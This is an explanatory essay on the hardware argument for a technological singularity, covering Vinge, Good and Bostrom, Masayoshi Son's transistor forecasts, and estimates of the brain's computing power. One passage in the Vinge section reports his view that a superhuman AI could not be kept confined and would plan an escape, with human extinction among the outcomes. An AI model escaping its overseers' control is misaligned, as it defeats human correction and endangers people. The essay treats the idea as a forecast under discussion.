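# The computing-power argument for a technological singularity, and whether its consequences can be foreseen

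## What is meant by a singularity, and the two claims made about it

A technological singularity is the supposed point at which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence and human affairs change radically. Most people who expect one think artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it, though some look to computer networks, brain implants or biology instead. Nobody has observed such an event, so the debate relies on extrapolated trends and analogies with earlier upheavals, especially the rise of humans among the other animals. Writers have used the word to mean several different things, which explains some of the disagreement.

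### From von Neumann to Vinge

In mathematics, a singularity is a place where something otherwise smooth stops behaving smoothly. The function 1/x has a definite value for every number except zero, and its size grows without limit as x approaches zero. Physicists use the word for places, such as the centre of a black hole, where their equations stop giving usable answers. The nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell applied a related idea to human affairs. He wrote of "singular points" at which a tiny difference decides a large outcome, and he held that prediction becomes impossible there. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* repeats his examples of a rock balanced on a mountainside and a spark that kindles a forest.

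The use of "singularity" for technological change goes back to John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to design the early computers. In a 1958 tribute, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about ever-accelerating technical progress, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. The remark is brief and second-hand, and it does not mention machines that think.

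The statistician I. J. Good brought thinking machines into the discussion in 1965, when he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it stayed docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before 2000, but nobody did. His reasoning starts from a machine that already exists and gives no grounds for expecting the first one. Later writers looked for those grounds in computer hardware.

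The mathematician and science-fiction author Vernor Vinge (1993) combined these ideas in *Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA sponsored. He observed that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the cause and essence of the event. Without it, he thought, acceleration would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He described four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. On that basis, he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

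Vinge expected the change to be fast because intelligence had already sped up invention. Natural selection tests a solution by letting animals live or die with it, but humans can test one in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations even faster would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. He thought science-fiction writers had felt the effect first. They had once been able to place the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but now their careful extrapolations met "an opaque wall across the future" within decades.

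Vinge also distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind better in kind, though he admitted that he could not say precisely what the strong form would be like. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind running at very high speed, doubting that a thousand years of dog life would add up to one human insight. He thought even weak superhumanity was dangerous. He did not believe that people could keep such a machine safely confined, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers has years to plan an escape. He counted human extinction among the possible outcomes. He did not expect governments to prevent the singularity, because each advance in automation brings a competitive advantage that a rival would seize.

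People who cite Vinge's essay for its dates tend to leave out the doubts it expresses. Vinge reported on a 1992 workshop whose participants disagreed widely about the brain. Most of them thought hardware parity was ten to forty years away. Hardware parity is the point at which a machine performs as many operations per second as a human brain is estimated to perform. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. A second minority suspected that single neurons do far more than researchers usually assume, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that if the second minority was right, the singularity might never come. He also expected the software to be tricky, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

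His later remarks are just as guarded. In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) ranked a very abrupt transition as the most likely future, followed by one in which no singularity happens because programmers never learn to manage complexity. In a talk, Vinge (2005) sketched how that failure might look. The effectiveness of software would grow only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each tenfold gain in hardware would add the same amount of usefulness. He called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely future barring catastrophe.

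### Three uses of one word

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Anders Sandberg counted nine meanings of the term in the literature and found that most discussion centers on three: accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the limit of prediction. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had distinguished the same three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, giving each a core claim and a bolder strong claim.

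The inventor Ray Kurzweil's theme is accelerating change. The core claim is that technology helps to produce more technology, so people who expect the next fifty years to bring as much change as the last fifty will expect too little. The strong version holds that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. Acceleration alone need not produce a singularity in the mathematical sense. In one of the growth models that Sandberg reviews, the stock of knowledge X grows according to dX/dt = gX^φ, where g is a constant and the exponent φ expresses how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the search for more. If φ equals 1, knowledge grows exponentially, which means it doubles at equal intervals and is finite at every date. If φ is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. With φ = 2 the interval halves each time, so if the first doubling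 takes ten years, the next takes five, and infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. Sandberg notes that hardly anyone believes in literally infinite progress, and he reads such a curve as a sign that something outside the model would have to intervene before knowledge became infinite.

The intelligence explosion is Good's feedback loop. Yudkowsky's core claim is that the loop exists, because minds improved by technology can improve the technology in turn. His strong claim is that the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* divides the loop into three, in which AI improves software, chip designs or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes much less time than building a factory.

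Yudkowsky names Vinge as the advocate of a limit on prediction. The core claim is that minds above the human level would make the future different in kind. The strong claim is that the future would be absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a superhuman mind will do would require being as intelligent as that mind. Many writers call this limit an "event horizon", after the boundary around a black hole, and the *FAI FAQ draft*, an explainer posted online for comment, credits Vinge with the comparison. A reader correctly objected that Vinge's 1993 essay mentions neither black holes nor event horizons. In 1998, however, Vinge said that he had borrowed "singularity" from general relativity, for a place where a simple smooth model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. He added that he never meant that anything becomes infinite. A limit on prediction also doesn't need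 a fixed date. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* describes a moving horizon instead, where faster progress reduces the number of years that people can see ahead, but the horizon keeps receding as they advance.

### Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability

Sandberg credits the three-way grouping to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea of a singularity for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and Bostrom was one of the 13 who did. He treated the three senses of the word as separate claims. Verticality is the claim that technological development will at some point become so fast that its curve on a graph runs almost straight up. Superintelligence is the claim that someone will create an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. Unpredictability is the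 claim that people today cannot know what will come after the singularity.

Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability can each hold without the other two. Verticality would hold alone if factories could build copies of themselves within a week, but human engineers still designed every product and published the plans. Output would multiply faster than in any known economy, yet outsiders could predict the next month fairly well. Superintelligence would hold alone if one machine could out-think the best scientists in every field, but its owners had successfully set it to work on malaria and its drugs still had to go through ten years of trials. The pace of change would stay moderate, and an informed observer could foresee much of what the machine would do. Unpredictability holds alone in the case of Maxwell's balanced rock, or in a political crisis where one official's decision settles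 whether two countries go to war.

Vinge did not treat the three as equally important. In his reply to the commentators, he called Verticality a plausible side effect of superintelligence. He agreed with Bostrom that very advanced manufacturing without superintelligence would not amount to a singularity, because the design problems would become too hard for the designers and progress would level off. Hanson objected to the timing, arguing in a message headed *Singularity* that most people would accept such a transformation as possible over a billion years, and that the radical part was the suggestion that it might take only a few. Bostrom thought it unfortunate that people had built Unpredictability into the definition. He asked whether a fast transition to superintelligence that turned out to be foreseeable would count as a singularity, which he regarded as a question about words. Under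 the definition at the start of this section it would count, and whether anyone can foresee the result remains an open question.

### The two claims

People often make two claims about a singularity together. The first is that it must come, because computer chips will eventually process more than the human brain does. The second is that nobody can foresee what will follow, even though the first claim is itself a confident forecast.

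Taken literally, the two claims are consistent, because one predicts the singularity's arrival and the other denies that anyone can foresee what follows. They conflict when someone uses trends from before the singularity to predict what comes after it. Yudkowsky's example is a person who describes the year 2099 by extending the current trend in computer chips past the first smarter-than-human machine. That person assumes that the trend will survive the event that is supposed to make prediction impossible.

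A person can accept either claim without the other. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) used estimates of the brain's processing power and of hardware growth to outline a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, yet Bostrom was also the commentator who doubted Unpredictability. Someone else might reject the "simple math" argument from computer chips and still hold that a superhuman mind would be unfathomable if one appeared. Vinge is associated with both claims, but his versions were weaker than saying that superhuman intelligence must come or that nobody can foresee its consequences. By 1998 he was saying that it was "a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continued, and that the progress it brought would be less understandable than past advances.

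### Neurons, chips and computation

The chip argument compares a brain with a machine. A human brain has tens of billions of nerve cells, called neurons. Each neuron collects signals from other neurons and, when these are strong enough together, sends a brief electrical pulse along its fibre. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to the next. The brain has far more synapses than neurons. Synapses differ in strength, and much of learning consists of changes in those strengths.

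A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. Engineers combine transistors into circuits that do logic and arithmetic, and a modern chip holds billions of them. The usual unit for this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 3.7 times 1.2. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures how fast a machine calculates. Neurons do not multiply decimal numbers, so any FLOP/s figure for a brain is a conversion that depends on the assumptions of whoever makes it.

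Moore's law, named after the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the chip industry has doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so at that pace the number grows roughly a thousandfold in twenty years and a millionfold in forty.

What a computer achieves with its transistors depends on its algorithm, the step-by-step procedure it follows. To find one name in an alphabetical list of a million, a computer that reads from the top may need a million comparisons. If it instead checks the middle name, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats, it needs about twenty. The better procedure speeds up this search as much as a machine fifty thousand times faster would. Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a method yields for a given amount of computation.

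Most current AI systems are neural networks, large collections of adjustable numbers loosely modelled on synapses. During training, computers process a vast number of examples and adjust these numbers to improve the outputs. When the finished system runs, the numbers stay fixed and computers use them to calculate a response to each new input. The developer pays for a training run once, and for running the system every time somebody uses it. Training compute is a total, measured in FLOP, while the run-time compute of a machine that has to keep pace with a person is a rate, measured in FLOP/s. Hardware parity compares rates, so it bears on whether a machine could run a brain-like mind in real time, but it does not show how much computation it would take to produce one.

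## The "simple math" argument, premise by premise

The case that chips will bring about a singularity compares a quantity that stays fixed with one that grows. "Simple math" is only a label for the inference. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the investor Masayoshi Son both argued along these lines in their own words. Written out in full, it has five steps:

1. The human brain performs a finite number of operations per second, B, and that number does not rise.
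2. The number of operations per second that a chip performs, C, grows exponentially.
3. Therefore C will at some point exceed B.
4. Once a machine performs at least B operations per second, people can make it as intelligent as a person.
5. Chips keep improving after that, so machines become more intelligent than people.

Only step 3 is arithmetic. A quantity that keeps doubling at regular intervals eventually passes any fixed number, so anyone who accepts the first two steps has to accept the third. Growth doesn't even have to be exponential, since chips that gained the same number of operations per second every year would also pass B, though much later. They would fail to pass B only if their speed leveled off below it.

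The first two steps are empirical claims. Few people doubt that the brain's rate is finite, because a brain has a limited number of cells and each can signal only so fast. It is also reasonable to treat the rate as fixed over a few decades, although biological improvement of the brain, one of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence, would raise it. Chip growth is partly a target that companies set for themselves, because, as Bostrom pointed out, manufacturers rely on Moore's law when they decide what sort of chip to develop next. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, wrote that companies that wanted to grow tried to beat the usual pace, and those that fell behind it lost business.

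Step 4 is a claim about what people can build, and "can" has two meanings here. It may mean that some program, known or unknown, would make such a machine as intelligent as a person. The brain is evidence for that, provided that a computer can reproduce whatever neurons do. Or it may mean that people will know how to produce the program by the time the hardware is ready. A forecast depends on this second meaning, which the existence of brains does little to support. Moravec argued from past experience that AI programs tend to improve as fast as researchers' computers do. His examples came from robot vision, where a million instructions per second had been enough to track a white line and a hundred million enough to follow a road. This pattern may or may not extend to general intelligence.

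Step 5 assumes that chips keep improving beyond B and that extra operations keep adding intelligence. The extra operations might add only speed, which would produce what Vinge calls weak superhumanity.

### When the curves cross

Suppose a chip performs C operations per second today and its performance doubles every d years. After t years it performs C × 2^(t/d). Setting this equal to B and solving for t gives the crossing time:

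t = d × log2(B/C)

Here log2(B/C) is the number of doublings the chip needs to match the brain, so the wait is that number multiplied by d, the length of each doubling. If the chip is a thousand times slower than the brain, it needs about ten doublings, which take about twenty years when d = 2 years.

Now suppose the estimate of the brain's computing power was too low by another factor of a thousand. The gap is then a million, which takes twenty doublings, or forty years, to close. A thousandfold error has moved the date by only twenty years. The delay is the same whatever the size of the original gap, because multiplying B by a thousand always adds ten doublings.

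| If the true B is higher by a factor of | d = 1 year | d = 18 months | d = 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 years later | 5 years later | 7 years later |
| 1,000 | 10 years later | 15 years later | 20 years later |
| 1 million | 20 years later | 30 years later | 40 years later |
| 10 billion | 33 years later | 50 years later | 66 years later |

This robustness is the argument's real strength. A forecaster who wants only a rough date can tolerate a very poor estimate of how much computation a brain performs. That matters because critics object that nobody knows the amount, and published estimates do differ enormously. The two minorities at Vinge's 1992 workshop put the gap at a thousand and ten billion, so they disagreed about the brain by a factor of ten million. With a two-year doubling time, those gaps close around 2012 and 2058, only 46 years apart. Moravec's 1978 essay *Today's Computers,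 Intelligent Machines and Our Future* described the machines of the time as a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system, which at the same pace implies that computers would catch up between 2011 and 2018.

Even as a forecast of hardware alone, the calculation is less secure in some respects than the table suggests. Each extra factor of a thousand adds only twenty years if chips keep improving for that long. Vinge thought they might not. If the gap was as large as ten billion, he expected hardware progress to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed for further progress. The formula assumes steady doubling, so a larger gap would only give a later date for the crossing.

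The wait is also proportional to the doubling time, d, so if d is twice as long as the forecaster assumed, the wait is twice as long. Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s, so forecasters could reasonably have chosen different values of d when he wrote.

Another choice is which machine to compare with the brain. Moravec thought that the biggest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of human brainpower. He doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available, so he asked when $1,000 would buy enough computing power. If power is proportional to price, switching to a $1,000 machine multiplies the gap by 20,000, to about two million, and closing it takes 21 doublings. Such a machine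 would match the brain in 2019 if each doubling takes a year, in 2029 if it takes 18 months, and in 2040 if it takes two years. Moravec himself expected suitable cheap machines in the 2020s.

All of this concerns the date of hardware parity. To get the date of a machine as intelligent as a person, a forecaster has to add a further term, s, for the years between parity and the discovery of how to use the hardware:

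arrival = d × log2(B/C) + s

An error in B enters this sum through a logarithm, but each year of error in s shifts the predicted arrival by a full year. The record of chip performance doesn't determine s. It would be negative if people found methods that needed less computation than the brain's, and infinite if they never found a method. So the argument's tolerance for bad estimates applies to step 3 but doesn't support step 4.

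### Vinge's dates

Vinge based his window of 2005 to 2030 for the singularity directly on the hardware trend. He named specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Without a named year, a prediction of "thirty years from now" can be renewed indefinitely.

Vinge did not show a calculation. His window is close to that of the workshop's majority, who expected hardware parity between 2002 and 2032. But they were estimating when hardware would match the brain, while he was estimating when minds that surpass it would arrive. Using nearly the same interval for both leaves little room for s, even though Vinge expected the software to take longer than the hardware. He also thought it was probably foolish to expect human-equivalent machines before hardware was as powerful as a brain. This makes parity a likely precondition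 for such machines, which is a weaker claim than parity being enough to produce them.

His window closes at the end of 2030, so as of October 2026 it is too early to count the forecast as a failure.

### Masayoshi Son's forecast

Son, the founder of the Japanese technology group SoftBank, made a version of the argument that has since been partly tested. He presented it to shareholders in 2010 and in a keynote at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in February 2017. He had a commercial stake in the argument. According to Fortune's *SoftBank Predicts Big Things for ARM's Internet of Things Business* (2017), he told the Barcelona audience that this vision was why he had spent $32 billion on the chip designer ARM.

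Son counted parts instead of operations per second. In the "Next 30-Year Vision" that SoftBank published from his 2010 speech, he put the human cerebrum at about 30 billion cells and calculated from Moore's law that a single chip would hold more than 30 billion transistors by 2018. He justified the comparison by describing brain cells and transistors as devices that are either on or off. He said he had done the same calculation twenty years earlier and got the same answer.

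The 2017 keynote follows the five steps closely. Sabin's *There's a New Prediction for the Singularity* reports Son as saying that the number of neurons in people had stayed the same for thousands of years, while chips would have a million times more transistors within thirty. He thought that with "a million times more binary systems", machines would be smarter than people, and that by 2047 a single chip would have an IQ of 10,000. Total Telecom reported an increase of only thirty times, but slides from SoftBank (2015) support the larger figure. They show 3 billion transistors in 2010, 30 billion in 2018 and 3 quadrillion in 2040.

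Those slides combine two rates of growth. A tenfold rise in the eight years to 2018 means one doubling every 2.4 years, which is slower than Moore's law. The hundred-thousandfold rise over the following 22 years means one doubling every 16 months. Son's near-term forecast was therefore cautious, but his longer-term forecast, which leads to superintelligence, assumed that progress would become almost twice as fast.

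The brain is usually estimated to have 86 billion neurons, nearly three times Son's figure. Sabin reports that Son was not worried about getting the number exactly right, and in the crossing-time formula the correction adds only about one and a half doublings, or three years. Son's choice to count neurons rather than synapses matters much more. Moravec put the number of synapses at about 100 trillion, and matching those with transistors would take almost twelve doublings beyond 30 billion, or 23 years. A count of parts also leaves out what the parts do. A transistor can switch more than a million times faster than a neuron can fire, but a neuron combines the signals from about a thousand synapses.

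The figure of 10,000 has even less support, since it doesn't follow from the transistor forecast. An IQ score ranks a person relative to other people. The average is 100, and on the usual scale each 15 points represent one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. A score of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average, where there are no people to compare with.

### What the transistor counts have reached

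Son's forecast for 2018 was nearly right. The largest chips from Nvidia, the main maker of AI hardware, are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. When the start-up Cerebras unveiled its first giant chip in 2019, the largest Nvidia GPU had 21.1 billion transistors, according to TweakTown, about half a doubling short of Son's 30 billion. By the time of Cerebras's second model, the largest GPU had about 54 billion, according to All About Circuits' *Mega Chip Packs 2.6 Trillion Transistors on One Huge Piece of Silicon*. GPUs thus passed 30 billion a year or two late, within the shift of several years that Son had allowed for in 2010.

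Transistor counts have since passed the higher estimate of the brain's neurons as well. *Final transistor count update of 2025* (Kohli, 2025) lists 184 billion for Apple's M3 Ultra, a processor for personal computers, and 208 billion for the leading GPU. Nvidia's Rubin, announced in January 2026, has 336 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops*, 2026), about four times the number of neurons in a brain. Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* gives 4 trillion for the company's current model, about 47 times the number of neurons.

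The gap between those two chips comes largely from how much silicon a maker treats as one chip. Cerebras's first model had 57 times as many transistors as Nvidia's largest GPU at the time, and 57 times the area. Nvidia has advertised a board as having "six trillion" transistors. PC Gamer calculated that this total would require about thirty of the largest single pieces of silicon, although the board carries only four GPU pieces and a central processor. A forecaster can move the crossing by several years in either direction by choosing what to count as one chip.

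Son predicted the growth in transistor counts eight years ahead and missed by very little, but this gives almost no support to his conclusion about intelligence. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for video games, has 92 billion transistors according to PC Gamer. That is more than a brain has neurons, yet the card does not think. The highest count on Kohli's list, 5.3 trillion, belongs to a flash-memory module, which stores data. AI systems did improve greatly in the years after chips passed the brain's neuron count, and most of them run on GPUs, so faster hardware plainly helped. But nobody found that a system became intelligent when its chip passed that count, whether it is taken as 30 billion or 86 billion.

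The rest of the forecast can't be judged yet, but the chips are behind schedule. To get from Rubin's 336 billion transistors to 3 quadrillion by 2040, the industry would need about thirteen doublings in fourteen years. At one doubling every two years, it would reach that number around 2052. Son, however, has brought his date forward. At SoftBank's shareholders' meeting in June 2024, Quartz reported, he expected artificial superintelligence within about a decade. He also changed the measure. According to Nordot, he spoke of AI 10,000 times smarter than the smartest human and compared whole AI models, working together, to the neurons of a brain. In 2017 he had compared transistors to neurons.

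### Eventually, by a date, inevitably

Advocates of the argument often move between three conclusions that need different support. The most modest is "eventually." For hardware, it requires only that B is finite and that growth does not stop before reaching it, so the exact figures hardly matter. In his 2010 speech, Son gave chips a millionfold advantage over the brain by 2100, but he also calculated a 100-quintillion-fold advantage a hundred years from the speech, which is 100 trillion times larger. He then remarked that computers would far exceed the brain even if the larger figure proved wrong. The drawback of such a claim is that waiting can never refute it, because it sets no date.

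A claim with a date is more useful because it can be proved wrong. It requires values for B, C and d, and a date for machine intelligence also requires s. In his 2018 forecast, Son specified what he was counting and when the crossing would come, so anyone can check it. His IQ forecast for 2047 has a date but no agreed measurement, so people could still disagree in 2047 about whether he was right.

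Saying that the singularity will "inevitably" happen is a different kind of claim, because it rules out every way the singularity could fail to happen. *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) reported that Son had called the singularity "inevitable" the year before. In October 2017 he described it as a crossing point that was coming "in this century for sure", according to *AI Will Have IQ of 10,000 in About 30 Years* (Liao, 2017). The crossing-time formula cannot justify such certainty, because it assumes continued growth and has no term for a war that destroys chip factories, a loss of investment or a ban.

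Vinge saw that inevitability needed its own argument. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", basing this on the competitive advantage of automation. This is a claim about how rivals behave, which can be judged without knowing anything about transistors. It is also conditional, as Vinge left open whether machines can have minds at all and described the signs to expect if no singularity was coming.

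## How the brain's computing power is estimated

The crossing-time formula needs a value for B, the number of operations per second that a brain performs. No instrument can measure B, so researchers estimate how much computation a machine would need to do what a brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, sorted these estimates into four methods after consulting more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. One method scales up from a part of the brain whose work a program can already do, and another adds up the signals that pass between neurons. The other two start from the brain's energy use and from the amount of information its connections carry.

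The results are easiest to compare as powers of ten, where each step up in the exponent is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and he saw less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He is a philosopher by training, and he warned that neuroscientists have no consensus and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

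### Scaling up from one part of the brain

Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its job is simple compared with that of most brain regions, and robot-vision programs already did something similar. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting edges or movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina seems to process about ten images per second. According to Moravec, a robot-vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect a single edge or movement. Matching the retina would therefore take:

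100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by 100,000 and got 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that all brain tissue computes as much as retinal tissue of the same size. Scaling by the number of neurons instead gives lower estimates. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier attempt that did this and arrived at 10^13, a tenth of his 1998 figure. The neuron counts in the 1998 article, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give only 10^12.

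Moravec offered two checks on his result. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were nearly equal. But he had not measured that fraction separately. If Kasparov could apply only one part in 3,000, the same reasoning would put the brain at about 10^16 instructions per second. The second check used the ratio of memory to speed. Computers have tended to have about one megabyte of memory for every million instructions per second, and a brain with 100 trillion synapses, each storing one byte, would have the same ratio if it ran at 10^14 instructions per second. But Moravec attributed the ratio in computers to what customers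 want from their machines, so there seems to be little reason to expect it in a brain.

Kurzweil applied the same method to other regions. Carlsmith reports that in 2005 Kurzweil scaled up from a model of how the auditory system locates sounds and reached 10^14 calculations per second. He also used a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. The simulation needed about 10^8 calculations per second for 10^4 neurons, or 10^4 per neuron. At that rate, a brain of 10^11 neurons would need 10^15. In 2012 he divided the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, into units he called pattern recognizers. Each would take about 3,000 calculations per cycle and run 100 cycles per second. His total of about 10^14 calculations per second implies some 300 million recognizers.

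These figures replaced Kurzweil's higher 1999 estimate of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, which he got by multiplying 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each. He also gave 10^19 as an upper bound for simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce a personality. His estimates span five orders of magnitude, mostly because he was estimating the requirements of different tasks.

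Carlsmith gave less weight to this method than to counting signals. Programs that imitate a region may leave out part of what it does, and the rest of the brain may work differently. Even the estimate for the retina is disputed. Researchers have fitted deep neural networks, which have several layers of units, to the behaviour of retinal ganglion cells, the neurons whose fibres leave the eye. Carlsmith estimates that these models, and a similar one of a cortical neuron, need 10^7 to 10^10 FLOP/s per cell. If each of the million ganglion cells needed a separate model, the retina would need at least 10^13 FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's figure. But much simpler formulas also predict the responses of this kind of cell quite well. In one test on natural film scenes, such a formula's predictions had a correlation of 80% with the cell's actual responses, while the cell's responses to repeated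 showings had a correlation of only 85 to 90% with one another. The results from the deep networks therefore show that a large amount of computation is enough, but a small amount might also be enough.

### Counting signals at synapses

Most published estimates use a more direct calculation, which multiplies the number of synapses by how often a signal arrives at each one and by the amount of computation needed to reproduce each signal's effect.

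The first factor, the number of synapses, is between 10^14 and 10^15. Carlsmith rounds the brain's 86 billion neurons to 100 billion, and the average neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses. Synapses are hard to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay shortly after death.

For the second factor, Carlsmith used 0.1 to 1 signal per second. Some neurons can fire more than 100 pulses, or spikes, per second, but spikes use too much energy for all the brain's neurons to sustain that rate. Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second across the neurons of the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. He estimated that the actual average was 0.16. Direct recordings often show higher rates, perhaps because electrodes tend to detect the most active cells. By one estimate, over 90% of the neurons in a cat's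 primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings may miss them.

The third factor is the number of FLOP per spike, which Carlsmith put at 1 to 100. When a spike reaches a synapse, it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A program can represent this with a single addition, which is one FLOP. The real effect is more gradual, because channels in the cell's membrane open and close over several milliseconds. Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate includes 40 FLOP for this process. Carlsmith raised the upper figure to 100 to leave room for other complications, such as the randomness with which synapses release chemical messengers.

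Multiplying the three low values together, and then the three high ones, gives the range:

10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s

10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

| Factor | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 | 10,000 |

The range covers four orders of magnitude. Two come from the FLOP per spike, and the synapse count and the firing rate contribute one each. Better microscopes and recordings could narrow the estimates of synapse count and firing rate, but the FLOP per spike depends on which details of a synapse matter for thought, which nobody knows yet. The middle of the range, measured in orders of magnitude, is 10^15, which is also Carlsmith's best guess for a model of this type. The extremes may be less likely than they appear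 in the table, because the factors are not fully independent. A brain with very many synapses per neuron might not have enough energy for its neurons to fire at the higher rate.

Older estimates were often higher because they assumed faster firing. Bostrom's 1998 estimate of 10^17 operations per second assumed 100 signals per second at each synapse, at least a hundred times Carlsmith's rate. Kurzweil's 1999 calculation assumed 200 and gave 2 × 10^16 operations per second. With Carlsmith's firing rates, it would give 10^13 to 10^14.

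The choice of unit can affect an estimate as much as the biology does. Bostrom counted each signal as five operations because he assumed that it carries five bits of information. In a 1996 estimate, Freitas counted each signal as one bit and then divided by 64, because the largest supercomputers of the time handled numbers in 64-bit blocks. This brought his total down to about 10^12. The difference in units alone makes Bostrom's count per signal more than 300 times Freitas's. Moravec used another unit, instructions per second, which isn't equivalent to operations because many computer instructions do no arithmetic.

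Another assumption is that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals. If each update takes at least one FLOP, updating 10^14 to 10^15 synapses a thousand times per second takes at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP per second. Carlsmith regarded the updates between spikes as an engineering problem, because a better-designed program could skip them. That seems reasonable if a synapse's strength stays constant between spikes, but less so if important changes continue during that time.

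### How much a single neuron computes

So far the calculation has treated the neuron as a simple device that adds up its inputs and fires when their sum is high enough. But the computation inside neurons can add a great deal to the estimate, even though synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one. A simulation may have to decide a thousand times per second whether each neuron should fire, while an average synapse receives at most one spike per second. This difference in frequency roughly cancels the difference in number.

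Neuroscientists' models of the neuron require very different amounts of computation. Integrate-and-fire models, the simplest common type, take about 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per cell, or around 10^15 for 100 billion cells. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which uses differential equations to describe the flow of charged particles through the cell membrane, takes about 10^6 per cell and 10^17 in total. Both totals fall within or at the edge of the range estimated from the synapse count.

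Both models also leave out the neuron's shape. Most signals arrive on dendrites, the branching fibres that lead to the cell body, and a branch may respond quite differently to several signals together than to each alone. If branches combine their inputs in complicated ways before anything reaches the cell body, a single neuron may compute as much as a small network.

Beniaguev and colleagues tested how large that network would have to be in a 2020 preprint that Carlsmith describes. They fed random signals to the synapses of a detailed computer model of one large neuron from the cortex, then trained a deep neural network to predict the model's output from the same signals, millisecond by millisecond. A network with seven layers of 128 channels each accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the modeled cell's voltage. Given one moment when the cell fired and another when it did not, the network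 gave the first a higher spike probability about 99% of the time. Beniaguev and colleagues attribute much of the complexity to the NMDA receptor, whose effects last relatively long and so allow signals from different moments to interact.

For networks like this one, Carlsmith gives a range of 10^7 to 10^10 FLOP/s per cell. At that rate, 100 billion neurons would need 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP/s. The top of that range is ten thousand times the top of the range from the synapse count.

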